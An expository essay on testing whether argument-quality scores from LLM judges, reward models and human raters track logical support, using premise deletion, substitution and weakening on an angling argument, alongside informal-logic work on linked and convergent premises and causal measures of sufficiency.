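# Testing whether argument scores track support by removing, changing and adding premises

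## What does it mean for a score to track support?

In logic, an argument is a claim together with the reasons offered for it. The claim is the *conclusion* and each reason is a *premise*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* adds a third component, the inference from the premises to the conclusion. *Support* concerns this inference and is the degree to which accepting the premises would justify a reader in accepting the conclusion.

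Teachers and debate judges have long graded arguments, and AI researchers now use language models to do it too. A *grader* can be a person, a large language model prompted to score texts (an *LLM judge*), or a model trained to output a number, such as the *reward models* developers use to train other models. In a typical case, from *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o rates from 1 to 5 whether the reasoning in a response logically supports its recommendation. The scenarios often involve conflicts of values, and GPT-4o is instructed not to reward or penalise a response for its stance.

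For a factual question, one could find out whether high-scoring arguments reach true answers more often than low-scoring ones. Nobody has an answer key for moral questions. It is still possible to find out whether a grader's scores rise and fall with the support that the premises give. Take this argument:

- P1: Hooked fish feel pain.
- P2: Causing pain merely for amusement is wrong.
- P3: Recreational anglers hook fish merely for amusement.
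- P4: Lost fishing line kills water birds.
- Conclusion: Recreational angling is wrong.

P1 (anglers cause pain), P2 (they do it merely for amusement) and P3 (causing pain merely for amusement is wrong) support the conclusion only together, while P4 supports it separately. Logicians call the first kind of premises *linked* and the second kind *convergent*.

### Relevance, acceptability and sufficiency

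Most work on argument quality still uses vocabulary from Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, whose textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977) helped to found informal logic, the study of arguments as people make them in ordinary language. On their account, a good argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines acceptable premises as true or acceptable in some other way, relevant premises as giving the conclusion at least some support, and sufficient premises as giving it enough support to warrant accepting it. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, lists the faults that Johnson and Blair matched to these criteria as the problematic premise, the irrelevant reason and the hasty conclusion.

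All three faults are easy to produce with the angling argument. Someone who doubts that fish can feel anything will find P1 problematic. A remark about where anglers buy their licences would be an irrelevant reason. Drawing the conclusion from P4 alone would be hasty, since the deaths of water birds might be a reason for better rules about fishing line without being a reason against angling itself.

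Blair later refined the wording in *Judging Arguments*, and two of his refinements matter for testing graders. First, he treats relevance as all-or-nothing. A reason is relevant if its truth would, without other grounds, make the conclusion more likely or more plausible, and all questions of strength belong to sufficiency. Second, he distinguishes a reason from a premise, because a reason usually consists of two or more premises that are relevant only together. For example, P2 bears on angling only when combined with P1 and P3.

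Blair describes relevance and sufficiency as criteria for the link between premises and conclusion. Acceptability is about the premises themselves. Support therefore covers relevance and sufficiency but not acceptability. A reader convinced that fish feel nothing can still see that P1, P2 and P3 would make a strong case if true, and should give the argument a high score for support even while rejecting it.

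Blair sees a difficulty with sufficiency in arguments about what to do, because an audience may accept every premise and still give more weight to other values. Even after both sides have made their best case, they may disagree about those weights in a way that no further argument will settle. He also counts moral arguments as *defeasible* when they appeal to rules with exceptions, meaning that good premises can give good reason for a conclusion that some further fact would overturn. *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, written some 30 years after the textbook, defends the criteria only in "much-modified roles". This is a serious problem for deciding whether the angling argument deserves a 3 or a 4, but a smaller one for comparing two versions of it. People who disagree about how much an angler's pleasure counts against a fish's pain can still agree that the case is weaker without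 P2.

### Why agreement with other raters does not settle it

Researchers normally validate an automated grader by comparing it with people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists the usual measures: correlation with human quality ratings, agreement with human choices between pairs of texts, and agreement with pooled human labels. None of these measures shows what the grader or the people are responding to. Suppose two raters both like fluent prose, and the better-supported arguments in a collection are also the more fluent ones because careful writers attend to both. The raters will agree with each other, and their scores will correlate with support, even though neither rater has followed the reasoning.

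Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017) showed in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge* that text length alone is a useful predictor of which arguments people find convincing. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) also found that longer arguments tend to get better ratings. A longer argument may contain more reasons, so a correlation with length does not prove bias, but agreement figures cannot separate the two explanations. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared generated texts of deliberately different quality, the longer text was the better one in 99.3% of comparisons, while human preferences picked the better text in only 66.9%, so a program that only counted words would have been more accurate than the human judges.

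Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turned this into a general check on the labels that researchers use to validate graders. They trained simple predictors on surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and formatting, and measured how many of the labels the predictors reproduced. On MT-Bench, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, the predictors matched 67.4% of the votes, where guessing would match 50%. If a grader matches two thirds of those votes, that is therefore no evidence that it understands content. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the human voters were partly influenced by length.

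People and models also share other biases. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), human and LLM judges both shift their preferences towards answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers are correct. Shared biases like these raise agreement between judges, and so does a shared liking for the conclusion. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of persuasion by language models, lists as a limitation that its annotators tended to favour messages that matched their existing beliefs. Two raters who detest angling may both give the angling argument top marks, and a third who detests it will agree with them.

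A grader's agreement with itself also does little to show that its scores track support. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) had Google's PaLM 2 score the same 304 arguments three times on 15 aspects of quality. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the runs agreed at 0.98. But a grader can be this consistent while measuring something unrelated to support, such as the number of commas. Three human experts agreed with each other at only 0.40 overall, and at 0.27 on sufficiency, which is whether the premises are enough to draw the conclusion. The 0.27 matters more here, because sufficiency is the aspect of argument quality closest to support, and the experts' low agreement makes their scores a weak standard for testing a grader on it.

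### Changing the argument and predicting the score

An alternative that doesn't use other raters is to edit the argument so that its support changes in a known direction, then check how the score responds. Chen and colleagues explain the reasoning by comparison with a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly stable but measures nothing. They require a valid grader to change its verdict when an edit changes the correct verdict, and to keep it when the edit does not.

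For support, the direction of the change has to be right as well. Write *s*(A) for the support in argument A, *g*(A) for the grader's score, and A′ for the edited version. The score tracks support if

- *s*(A′) < *s*(A) implies *g*(A′) < *g*(A),
- *s*(A′) > *s*(A) implies *g*(A′) > *g*(A), and
- *s*(A′) = *s*(A) implies *g*(A′) = *g*(A), give or take the grader's ordinary noise.

To apply this, we only need to know which of two versions of the argument has the higher *s*. For well-chosen edits, we can tell from the argument's content. Here are six edits to the angling example.

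| Edit | What the grader now reads | Support score should | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete P2 | P1, P3 and P4 only | Fall | No remaining premise makes causing pain wrong |
| Swap P3 for a premise from another argument | "Bakers start work before dawn" in place of P3 | Fall | Nothing now shows that anglers act merely for amusement |
| Weaken P1 | "Hooked fish may feel pain" | Fall | P2 condemns causing pain, and the premises now show only a risk of it |
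| Add an irrelevant reason | "Fishing licences are sold online" as a fifth premise | Stay the same | The sentence has no bearing on whether angling is wrong |
| Reverse the conclusion | "Recreational angling is not wrong" | Fall to near the bottom | The premises now count against the conclusion |
| Paraphrase | The same claims in different words | Stay the same | The premises and the inference are the same |

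The predictions treat the stated premises as the whole case, which is a simplification, especially for P2. Almost everyone already accepts that it is wrong to cause pain for fun, so a reader may supply P2 without noticing its absence and see little loss. The swap has a similar problem because the word "recreational" in the conclusion hints at P3. But the hint is weaker than it seems. Many recreational anglers eat what they catch, so the argument still has to state the claim made by "merely". The swap also has the advantage over deletion of keeping the same number of premises and roughly the same length. A grader that rewards arguments for having more reasons would lower the score after the deletion but not after the swap.

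The weakened P1 is the subtlest of the six. Changing one word makes the premise easier to believe, but the premises then give less support to the unchanged conclusion. If we know only that fish may feel pain, the premises establish that anglers risk causing it, and whether taking that risk for amusement is wrong is a separate moral question that P2 doesn't cover. Softening the conclusion to "recreational angling may be wrong" would restore much of the lost support, since Blair measures sufficiency against the conclusion as the arguer has qualified it.

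LLM judges seem to overlook small changes of this sort. Chen and colleagues asked seven of them whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, after setting each judge to keep its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They most often missed the removal of a hedge such as "may", which they caught 21% of the time. The rate may well differ for moral arguments, since Chen and colleagues tested scientific claims and removed hedges, whereas the table adds one. The result is still a reason to doubt that an untested grader will notice "may feel pain".

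The last two rows that predict no change, the licence sentence and the paraphrase, test whether the score moves when it should not. The reversal changes only the conclusion, so a score that stays high there must depend on something other than the link between the premises and the conclusion.

### Support is one part of quality

The table applies to scores meant to measure support, but many scores are meant to measure something else, or several things together. The most widely used scheme in computational work, which Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also adopted, has 15 dimensions, with overall quality at the top and three main dimensions below it. *Cogency* covers Johnson and Blair's three criteria. *Effectiveness* is success in persuading an audience, and includes clarity, emotional appeal, the author's credibility, suitable language and good order. *Reasonableness* is about helping to resolve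 a disagreement, including whether the argument answers enough objections. These three follow the old division between logic, rhetoric and dialectic, which treat an argument as a justification, an attempt to persuade and a move in an exchange, respectively.

How persuasive an argument is often differs from how well its premises support its conclusion. *ARGUS* (2026), an analysis of storytelling in online arguments, found that a one-unit rise in its measure of narrative increased the odds of changing a reader's mind by about 57%, after controlling for length and differences between authors. Length also raised the odds. An unrelated paper with the same name, *ARGUS* (2026), presents a system that generates persuasive arguments. Its annotators described one rival system's output as "correct but rigid" and gave credit elsewhere for analogies and vivid narration. Adding a story about a particular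 trout could make the angling argument far more persuasive without strengthening the support for its conclusion. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of 83 papers by Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, cites work in which traits of the audience often affected persuasion more than the language of the argument did.

An overall score can therefore differ from the table without being wrong. The sentence about licences doesn't change support, but it is off topic, which counts against clarity, so a grader of overall quality may fairly take off a mark. Weakening P1 lowers support but makes the premise more acceptable, so a score for cogency, which includes both, could rise or fall. Adding a reply to the objection that fish lack the brain structures for pain would raise reasonableness, and perhaps support as well. Even the GPT-4o judge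 in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, whose task is to assess "logical quality", also checks whether a response deals with the central trade-offs and constraints. It could give different marks to two responses whose reasons support their recommendations equally well.

To get a score for support, one therefore has to ask for it specifically. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues come close to this in their simplified instructions for students, which have the rater assume that the reasons are true and then judge whether any other reason is necessary to reach the conclusion. With that assumption, the rater doesn't have to judge whether the reasons are acceptable. It is less clear whether graders act on such distinctions. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 models choose the better of two arguments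 on logic, on rhetoric and on dialectic, and compared the choices with those of crowdworkers. The best model matched the crowdworkers on 53.0% of pairs for logic, 52.8% for rhetoric and 53.0% for dialectic. Always giving the most common answer would have matched them on 48.3% for logic. The near-identical figures could mean that the model judged three different qualities equally well, or that the model or the crowdworkers formed a single general impression of each argument and reported it three times.

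## How much should a score fall when a premise is removed?

*Premise ablation* means deleting one or more premises and scoring the argument again. Predicting the result means estimating how much the score should change, as well as in which direction. In the angling argument, the main case fails without P1 (hooked fish feel pain) but stands without P4 (lost fishing line kills water birds). A grader that took one mark off for either deletion would correctly lower the score both times but misjudge how much the argument depends on each premise.

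How much the score should fall depends on whether the premises are linked or convergent. Freeman (2024), in *Reply to Yu and Zenker*, illustrates the distinction with a student called Martina. Martina scored in the 98th percentile, and anyone who did so will get a scholarship, so Martina will get one. These premises are linked. If the second is replaced with the fact that Martina is a gifted soccer player, the premises become convergent, since each is now a reason by itself. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, gives a moral example of convergence, an argument that the death penalty should be abolished because it breaks human rights codes, cannot be reversed if the convict was innocent, deters no better than a long prison term, and isn't needed to stop the convict from repeating the crime. If any one of these reasons is removed, the other three still support the conclusion.

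### Vorobej's elimination test

Vorobej (1994), in *The TRUE Test of Linkage*, treats a linked argument as one with a weak link, a premise whose loss would radically undermine the conclusion. He rejects testing for linkage by checking whether each premise supports the conclusion on its own, because he thinks this picks out the wrong arguments.

One isolation test counts an argument as linked if at least one premise is irrelevant on its own. Adding a sentence about fishing licences would then turn any argument into a linked one. Another version counts an argument as linked if all the premises together give much more support than a single premise does. Vorobej's counterexample has 26 premises: Queen Anne is rich, Queen Beatrix is rich, and so on to Queen Zenobia, therefore all queens are rich. One rich queen is far weaker evidence than 26, so the argument passes as linked. But a critic who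 discredits the premise about Queen Beatrix still faces 25 others, and the argument has no weak link. Critics normally attack one premise while the rest stay in place, and Vorobej builds his own test on the same pattern:

1. Take the set of premises *P* and the conclusion *C*, and write Supp(*P*, *C*) for the support that *P* gives *C*.
2. Grade that support. It is *maximal* if the premises could not all be true while the conclusion was false, *intermediate* if they give some support short of that, and *null* if they give none.
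3. Form every set that lacks exactly one premise. Vorobej calls these *zapped* premise sets, and an argument with four premises has four of them.
4. Grade the support that each zapped set gives the conclusion.

An argument is linked if it meets three conditions: it has at least two premises, its support is maximal or intermediate, and at least one zapped set *q* has a lower grade than the full set (Supp(*q*, *C*) < Supp(*P*, *C*)). If it meets only the first two, it is convergent. An argument whose premises give no support is neither, since it has no support to lose. "TRUE" in the title stands for Type Reduction Upon Elimination, where a "type" is one of the three grades.

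### The angling argument under the test

Assuming the hook is what hurts the fish, P1, P2 and P3 alone give maximal support if P2 (causing pain merely for amusement is wrong) has no exceptions, because they then leave no room for recreational angling to be permissible. Removing any one leaves two premises that, read strictly as stated, don't bear on whether angling is wrong, so the support drops to null and the argument is linked. If P2 is instead a rule with exceptions, as Blair thinks many moral rules are, the three premises give intermediate support. Removing one still reduces the support to null, so the argument is linked on this reading too.

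If we grant that killing birds counts against an activity, P4 gives the conclusion some support by itself, and the full argument gets the following grades.

| Premises | Grade if P2 has no exceptions | Grade if P2 has exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Maximal | Intermediate |
| Without P1 | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Without P2 | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Without P3 | Intermediate | Intermediate |
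| Without P4 | Maximal | Intermediate |
| Verdict on the whole argument | Linked | Convergent |

If P2 has exceptions, adding P4, a weak point about water birds, turns a linked argument into a convergent one. P1, P2 and P3 still depend on one another, but P4 now keeps the argument at the intermediate grade whichever of them is removed. The removal greatly reduces support, from a fairly strong case to a minor complaint about litter, but the intermediate grade is broad enough to cover both.

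Vorobej notes that finer grades would make more arguments count as linked. Splitting "intermediate" into strong and weak would correct the right-hand column, because removing P1 would lower the argument from strong to weak while removing P4 would leave it strong. But if every small loss of support counted as a change of grade, the argument about the 26 queens would count as linked too, so the splitting has to stop somewhere, and the test doesn't specify where.

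Vorobej treats linkage as a property of a whole argument, so the verdict "linked" in the left-hand column means only that the argument has a weak link somewhere. It does not imply that deleting P4 should seriously weaken the argument. The separate rows are more useful than the verdict for predicting scores.

The test has an exception here too, because a valid argument stays valid after losing any one premise if its premises divide into two groups that each prove the conclusion. If someone replaced P4 with a second conclusive case against angling, a grader would be right to keep the score at the top after any single deletion.

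### From grades to amounts

An experimenter can't tell from three grades whether a score of 8 should fall to 7 or to 2. Robert Yanal, another informal logician, proposed a way to calculate how much support convergent premises give together. Goddu sets it out and then criticises it in *Against the "Ordinary Summing" Test for Convergence*. In Yanal's method, each separate reason removes a share of the uncertainty that the others have left. If one premise alone gives the conclusion a probability of 0.3 and a second alone gives it 0.4, the second removes 40% of the remaining 0.7, and together they give 0.3 + 0.28 = 0.58.

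Suppose that P1, P2 and P3 together give the conclusion of the angling argument support of 0.8, that any two of them give it none, and that P4 alone gives it 0.2. All four then give 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.84. Deleting P4 lowers support by 0.04, and deleting P1 lowers it by 0.64. Deleting P2 after P1 lowers it no further, because P2 and P3 give no support without P1. A grader that counted reasons would lower its score by the same amount for each of these three deletions.

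These figures illustrate the pattern but can't serve as targets. Goddu points out that Yanal's sum equals the true joint probability only in very specific circumstances, and argues that it misclassifies even the examples Yanal chose as clear cases. An older disagreement concerns whether separate reasons add up at all. Hitchcock reports that the philosopher John Pollock doubted it, holding that a conclusion supported by several separate arguments is only as well justified as the strongest of them makes it. Marcin Selinger, who has published a formula for combining arguments, holds that each new independent argument reduces the remaining uncertainty. On his scale, where 0.5 is neutral, two arguments that each confer 0.75 together confer 0.875. Hitchcock sees a conflict of intuitions here and leaves open whether any argument could settle it.

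If P4 counts as a separate argument, deleting it should leave the score unchanged according to Pollock and lower it slightly according to Selinger. A fair test should accept either result. It can still require the score without P1 to be lower than the score without P4, since on both views the argument that keeps P1, P2 and P3 is much stronger. This requirement concerns only the order of the two scores, so it applies to a 5-point scale as well as a 100-point one.

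Removing a premise also differs from doubting it. Vorobej uses elimination to represent a premise dropping out of consideration after a critic shows it is unacceptable. Hitchcock objects that a doubtful premise can weaken an argument more than a missing one. His example is an argument that doctors should not deceive patients about their condition. One premise is that everyone would agree, on reflection, that it would be worse for the public to know that doctors may deceive patients than to know that they may not. The major premise is that breaking the moral rule against deception is not justified under such conditions. If a reader doubts this general principle, Hitchcock thinks the argument gives weak support at best, whereas the same argument without it might reasonably seem to give moderate support. So a small fall in score after a premise is deleted doesn't show that the fall would be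 just as small if the grader had reason to doubt the premise.

### Does the test assume its own answer?

Vorobej's test requires judging how well the premises support the conclusion before and after each removal. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, object that this whole family of tests works in the wrong order. Logicians usually treat identifying structure as preparation for judging strength, but these tests need a judgement of strength to find the structure.

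The objection is serious for anyone who needs an answer key. Suppose an experimenter uses Vorobej's test to sort premises into linked and convergent, predicts larger falls for the linked ones, and finds that the grader's scores match the prediction. The experimenter called those premises linked because support seemed to fall a lot without them, so the prediction repeats that judgement. The result shows only that the grader and the experimenter have similar opinions about strength, which is the kind of agreement between raters that ablation was supposed to replace.

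Vorobej anticipated the complaint in 1994 and gave two replies. The first is that all the rival tests also depend on judgements of relevance or strength. The second is that evaluation happens in stages, so an early judgement can guide what a critic does next. The second reply is a good one for a critic who wants to know which premise to attack, but it doesn't help an experimenter, who needs evidence from outside the judgement. Hitchcock draws a blunter conclusion: "Better just to do the evaluation and forget about the classification." An experimenter can follow this advice by comparing the support in the two versions directly, without classifying the premises as "linked" or not.

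Some of those comparisons are much more reliable than others. We can check whether support is maximal by testing for consistency, without weighing one consideration against another. If P2 has no exceptions, nobody can coherently describe a case in which P1, P2 and P3 are all true and recreational angling is fine. Without P1, such a case is easy to describe, since fish might feel nothing. No similar check exists for how much P4 adds, so an answer key that depends on it will reflect any disagreements its writers have about birds.

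Yu and Zenker also find an inconsistency in how people apply the tests. In one example, someone infers that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. Most analysts call these two premises convergent, which, on tests of sufficient support, implies that the wet suit is enough by itself. But when the premise about his hair is replaced with the premise that a wet swimming suit implies swimming, the same analysts call the pair linked, which implies that the wet suit is not enough by itself. The same inconsistency can arise with the angling argument. P4 counts against angling only if the reader assumes that killing birds is bad. A reader allowed to assume that could just as well assume P2, and then P1 and P3 would support the conclusion without P2 being stated. An experimenter therefore has to decide before grading which unstated premises to allow,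 and apply that decision to every version of the argument.

Yu and Zenker argue that false premises give no support, so a test of support must assume that the premises are true. This further objection has less force against Vorobej, whose grades already concern what the premises would show *if* they were true. This kind of grading defines support in the same way.

### Finding the structure without judging strength

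Freeman says readers can recognise linked premises without estimating strength, by checking whether the premises must be taken together to make a relevant reason. In *Freeman's Syntactic Criterion for Linkage*, Hitchcock finds an earlier version of this criterion often easy to apply, but denies that readers can sharply separate analysis from evaluation when applying it.

Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, instead counts *argument schemes*, which are common patterns of reasoning such as the appeal to expert opinion. An argument is linked if it can contain only one instance of a scheme, and convergent if it can contain several, of the same scheme or different ones. "Warren Buffett is an expert in investing, and he asserts that Coca-Cola is worth investing in" is one appeal to an expert, so its premises are linked. The wet suit and the plastered hair are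 two signs of swimming, so they are convergent, while the wet suit and the rule about wet suits make up one argument from a sign, so they are linked. This removes the inconsistency, because the wet suit plays the same part in both arguments. False premises don't change the classification either, since an appeal to expert opinion uses the same scheme even when the expert is a bad one.

On this approach, P1, P2 and P3 would presumably form one instance, the application of a moral rule to a case, and P4 would form another, an appeal to bad consequences. The whole argument would then be convergent whether or not P2 has exceptions. Yu admits that the method needs a complete list of schemes, and he relies on a published compendium of 65. He also accepts that schemes overlap, but argues that the count is the same whichever of two labels we give a piece of reasoning.

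Yu's method groups premises without relying on anyone's view of their strength, but it doesn't show how far a score should fall when one is removed. Yu splits the Buffett argument into four premises, including "he once evaluated the Coca-Cola company" and "he asserted that it is a good company", and counts all four as linked. Yet the first adds almost nothing to the second, so deleting it should hardly change the score. Predicting a large fall requires the further claim that the scheme fails without the deleted premise, which is a judgement about support.

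### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Research on causation offers a more exact vocabulary for what happens when something is taken away or added. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define two quantities for a possible cause *X* and an effect *Y*, each of which either happens (1) or doesn't (0). Write *Y*(*X*=1) for the value that *Y* would take if someone made *X* happen, and *Y*(*X*=0) for its value if someone prevented *X*. In this notation:

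- Probability of necessity: PN = P(*Y*(*X*=0) = 0 | *X* = 1, *Y* = 1)
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(*Y*(*X*=1) = 1 | *X* = 0, *Y* = 0)

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that, when the cause and the effect both occurred, the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that, when neither occurred, introducing the cause would have produced the effect.

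PN and PS can differ widely. Suppose that a water bird dies at 90% of the lakes where anglers lose line and at 60% of other lakes. Suppose also that the two groups of lakes are otherwise alike and that lost line never saves a bird. Tian and Pearl's formulas then give PN = (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9, or one in three, and PS = (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or three in four. Adding line to a lake with neither lost line nor a dead bird would probably kill a bird, but at a lake with both, the bird would probably have died anyway. Without the two assumptions, the percentages would not determine PN or PS, because both depend on what would have happened in circumstances that didn't arise.

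Deleting a premise resembles the probability of necessity (PN), because it starts from a complete argument and takes something out. As with PN, the loss is small when other reasons still support the conclusion. Sufficiency in the informal logicians' sense seems closer to the probability of sufficiency (PS), and researchers have tried to measure it that way.

### Estimating sufficiency with language models

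*CASA* (Liu, Feng and Chang, 2024) describes a system that estimates the probability of sufficiency (PS) for an argument in ordinary prose, such as "You shouldn't trust Donald's views about politics. He's an alcoholic." A language model first separates the premise from the conclusion. It then writes three short contexts in which both are false, for instance one where a sober Donald bases his views on personal experience. Next it revises each context to include the premise, so that Donald is now an alcoholic whose views still rest on personal experience. A second model, trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another, decides whether the conclusion holds in each revised context, and the system takes the majority verdict. In this example the conclusion doesn't hold, so CASA judges the premise insufficient. When an argument has several premises, CASA tests each one in contexts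 where all the others are true.

Liu and colleagues used two collections of fallacious and correct arguments, after checking by hand that the fallacies were failures of sufficiency. One collection has 200 examples of informal reasoning from BIG-bench, a large set of tests for language models, and the other has 106 arguments from articles on climate change. They didn't use existing labels for sufficiency because annotators disagree so much about them. They ran CASA on two small models from 2023, Tulu and Llama 2, and compared it with asking the same models directly for a verdict.

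| Collection | Llama 2, asked directly | CASA with Llama 2 | Always answering "insufficient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | 70.0% | 79.0% | 71.5% |
| Climate | 51.9% | 67.9% | 71.7% |

The last column follows from the share of fallacious arguments in the collections, 143 of 200 and 76 of 106. On the climate arguments, CASA was right less often than a program that rejected everything. It did better on macro-F1, which weights the two kinds of argument equally, scoring 61.2% where blanket rejection would score about 42%. So CASA can tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, and the causal steps contribute to this. When Liu and colleagues left out the step that inserts the premise into a contrary context, macro-F1 on BIG-bench fell from 73.4% to 65.8%. They did not test whether CASA's estimate falls when someone deletes a premise from a good argument. Telling two unrelated arguments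 apart is a different task, because they differ in much more than support.

Gurcke, Alshomary and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation*, reasoned that if premises are sufficient, a reader who sees only the premises should be able to work out the conclusion. They hid the conclusions of 1,029 arguments from student essays, trained a language model to fill them in, and gave the results to a classifier that predicted whether human annotators had marked each argument as sufficient.

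The generated conclusions barely helped. A classifier given the full text reached a macro-F1 of 0.876, and one given everything except the conclusion reached 0.875. The second classifier can predict the labels well, but it can't be measuring support for a conclusion it never receives, and its output would be the same if the conclusion were replaced with its opposite. Gurcke and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognize good premises, and that students who write good premises also tend to draw conclusions that follow from them.

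The underlying idea also has a weakness, because premises don't determine a single conclusion. Gurcke and colleagues examined 50 arguments that annotators had marked as insufficient. For 29 of them, the model wrote a conclusion that the premises did support, usually by changing the subject or making the claim more specific. Given only the premise that lost line kills water birds, a model might produce the sensible conclusion that anglers should collect their line. If it didn't produce "recreational angling is wrong", that would be some evidence that P4 is insufficient for that conclusion, but if it did, it might only have predicted what the writer was likely to think.

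### Moral premises are not causes

CASA uses PS, a measure of causation, but premises often support a conclusion without causing it. In Yu and Zenker's example, a wet swimming suit is decent evidence that a man has been swimming. But if he is dry and hasn't been swimming, soaking his suit doesn't make it true that he swam, so PS is zero. CASA is exposed to this problem because each of its contexts begins with the conclusion false. If a model adds the wet suit and changes nothing else, the premise will come out as insufficient. If the model also rewrites the story so that the man swam, it is no longer carrying out the intervention that defines PS.

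Moral arguments raise different problems for different premises. P1 fits the method fairly well. If we start with a case where fish feel nothing and angling is harmless, keep P2 and P3 true, and then change the case so that hooked fish feel pain, angling becomes wrong. The conclusion therefore depends on P1 in the way that PS requires, even though the pain doesn't cause the wrongness as a later event, the way lost line causes a bird's death.

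P2 fits badly, because a moral principle isn't an event that someone could introduce. Many philosophers hold that basic moral principles are true in every possible situation if they are true at all. If they are right and P2 is true, there is no situation without P2 to start from. A language model told to write one anyway may well describe a society that approves of cruelty. Inserting P2 would then change what people in the story believe about causing pain, not whether causing it is wrong.

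The method can fail for P4. CASA would need a context in which P1, P2 and P3 are true and angling is not wrong. If P2 has no exceptions, no such context is possible, and PS for P4 is undefined. If P2 does have exceptions, the model has to generate one, perhaps that the pain is slight and brief. The estimate for P4 will then depend on whether the deaths of some birds outweigh the particular exception the model generated.

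Dropping the causal reading but keeping the search for contrary cases removes most of these difficulties. A revised context in which every premise holds and the conclusion fails is a counterexample, and support is maximal when no counterexample is possible. An experimenter could therefore have a model look for counterexamples to the angling argument with and without P1, and have people check that each one is coherent. If counterexamples turn up only when P1 is missing, the experimenter has good grounds to expect a lower score without it, and doesn't need to decide how much a fish's pain matters.

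## When is a steady or rising score not a mistake?

Suppose a grader gives the angling argument an 8, someone deletes P2 (causing pain merely for amusement is wrong), and the score stays at 8. On a strict reading this is an error, but most readers would supply P2 themselves without noticing, and it isn't obvious that they would be wrong to.

### Premises that readers supply

An argument with an unstated premise is an *enthymeme*. Most everyday arguments are enthymemes, since stating everything the audience already believes would be tedious. Readers supply the missing premise by following the *principle of charity*, which means interpreting an argument in the most reasonable form that fits the author's words. The shortened angling argument mentions pain and amusement and then concludes that angling is wrong. P2 is the most natural way to connect the pain and amusement to that conclusion.

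Charity needs a limit, though, because any argument becomes valid if a reader adds the premise "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". A grader that accepted this premise would give full marks to "fishing licences are sold online, so recreational angling is wrong", and no deletion would lower its scores. A sensible limit is to add only what the author evidently relied on and the audience would grant. P2 easily meets both conditions. If P1 (hooked fish feel pain) is deleted, the other premises make it obvious that the author needs it, but many readers doubt it, and a grader that supplied it would be doing the author's work. The same goes for P3 (anglers hook fish merely for amusement), which anyone who eats their catch will deny.

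So charitable reading undermines only the prediction that the score falls when P2 is deleted. Deleting P1 or P3 should still lower the score, and even a charitable reader has no reason to find the conclusion better supported without P2 than with it.

Some philosophers would deny that the shortened version lacks anything. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy considers someone who says "that is stealing, and therefore you should not do it". He takes this to mean "that is stealing and wrong for that reason", rather than as short for an argument with a second premise, that stealing is always wrong. Dancy is a *particularist*, someone who thinks moral judgement doesn't depend on a supply of general principles. On this view, P1 and P3 give the whole reason, and P2 is a generalisation that the author could have left out. Dancy adds that the remark then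 isn't an inference at all, and if so, it is hard to see what a support score would measure.

Telling the grader to score only the words on the page is fair, and it brings back the prediction for P2 if the grader complies. But nobody can follow that instruction literally, because a reader has to know what angling is and accept the step from the premises to the conclusion. Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that writing this step down as a further premise doesn't help, because the reader then needs another step to get from the longer list to the conclusion, and so on without end. A workable instruction therefore has to list what the grader may assume, for instance logic, the meanings of words and ordinary facts about fishing, and rule out any moral principle the author hasn't stated.

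The instruction also determines whether the score measures how much of the case the author wrote down (strict) or how good the case is as its audience would understand it (charitable). Experimenters can avoid choosing between the two by making either of two edits. They can delete premises that readers couldn't supply themselves, such as a survey finding about why people fish or a principle that many people reject. Or they can block the repair by replacing P2 with "The author takes no position on whether causing pain for amusement is wrong." If the grader still gives an 8, charity can't justify the score, although a particularist might maintain that the fish's pain counts against angling anyway.

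### Kagan and the bathtub

A deletion test removes one consideration from an argument, keeps the rest fixed and looks for a difference. Moral philosophers often compare actions that differ in one factor in the same way, and Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticized how they interpret the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains the dispute with two cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to drown his, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and doesn't save him. Rachels designed the cases to differ only in that Smith kills his cousin and Jones lets his die. Jones seems to behave just as badly as Smith, so Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

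According to Kagan, this conclusion assumes that the moral status of an act is a sum of separate contributions from each factor. If so, exchanging killing for letting die would change the total by the same amount in every pair of cases, and one pair without a difference would prove that the amount is zero. But other pairs give the opposite result. Frances Kamm imagines a runaway trolley heading for five people, which a bystander could turn towards five others. Turning it would kill five and leaving it would let five die, and Kamm thinks it clear that the bystander must not turn it. Anyone who adds up factors and accepts both examples has to say both that killing is worse than letting die and that it isn't. Kagan also asks why the factors should be added rather than multiplied. If they are multiplied, a factor that matters a great deal in one case makes no difference in another where the factor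 it is multiplied by is zero.

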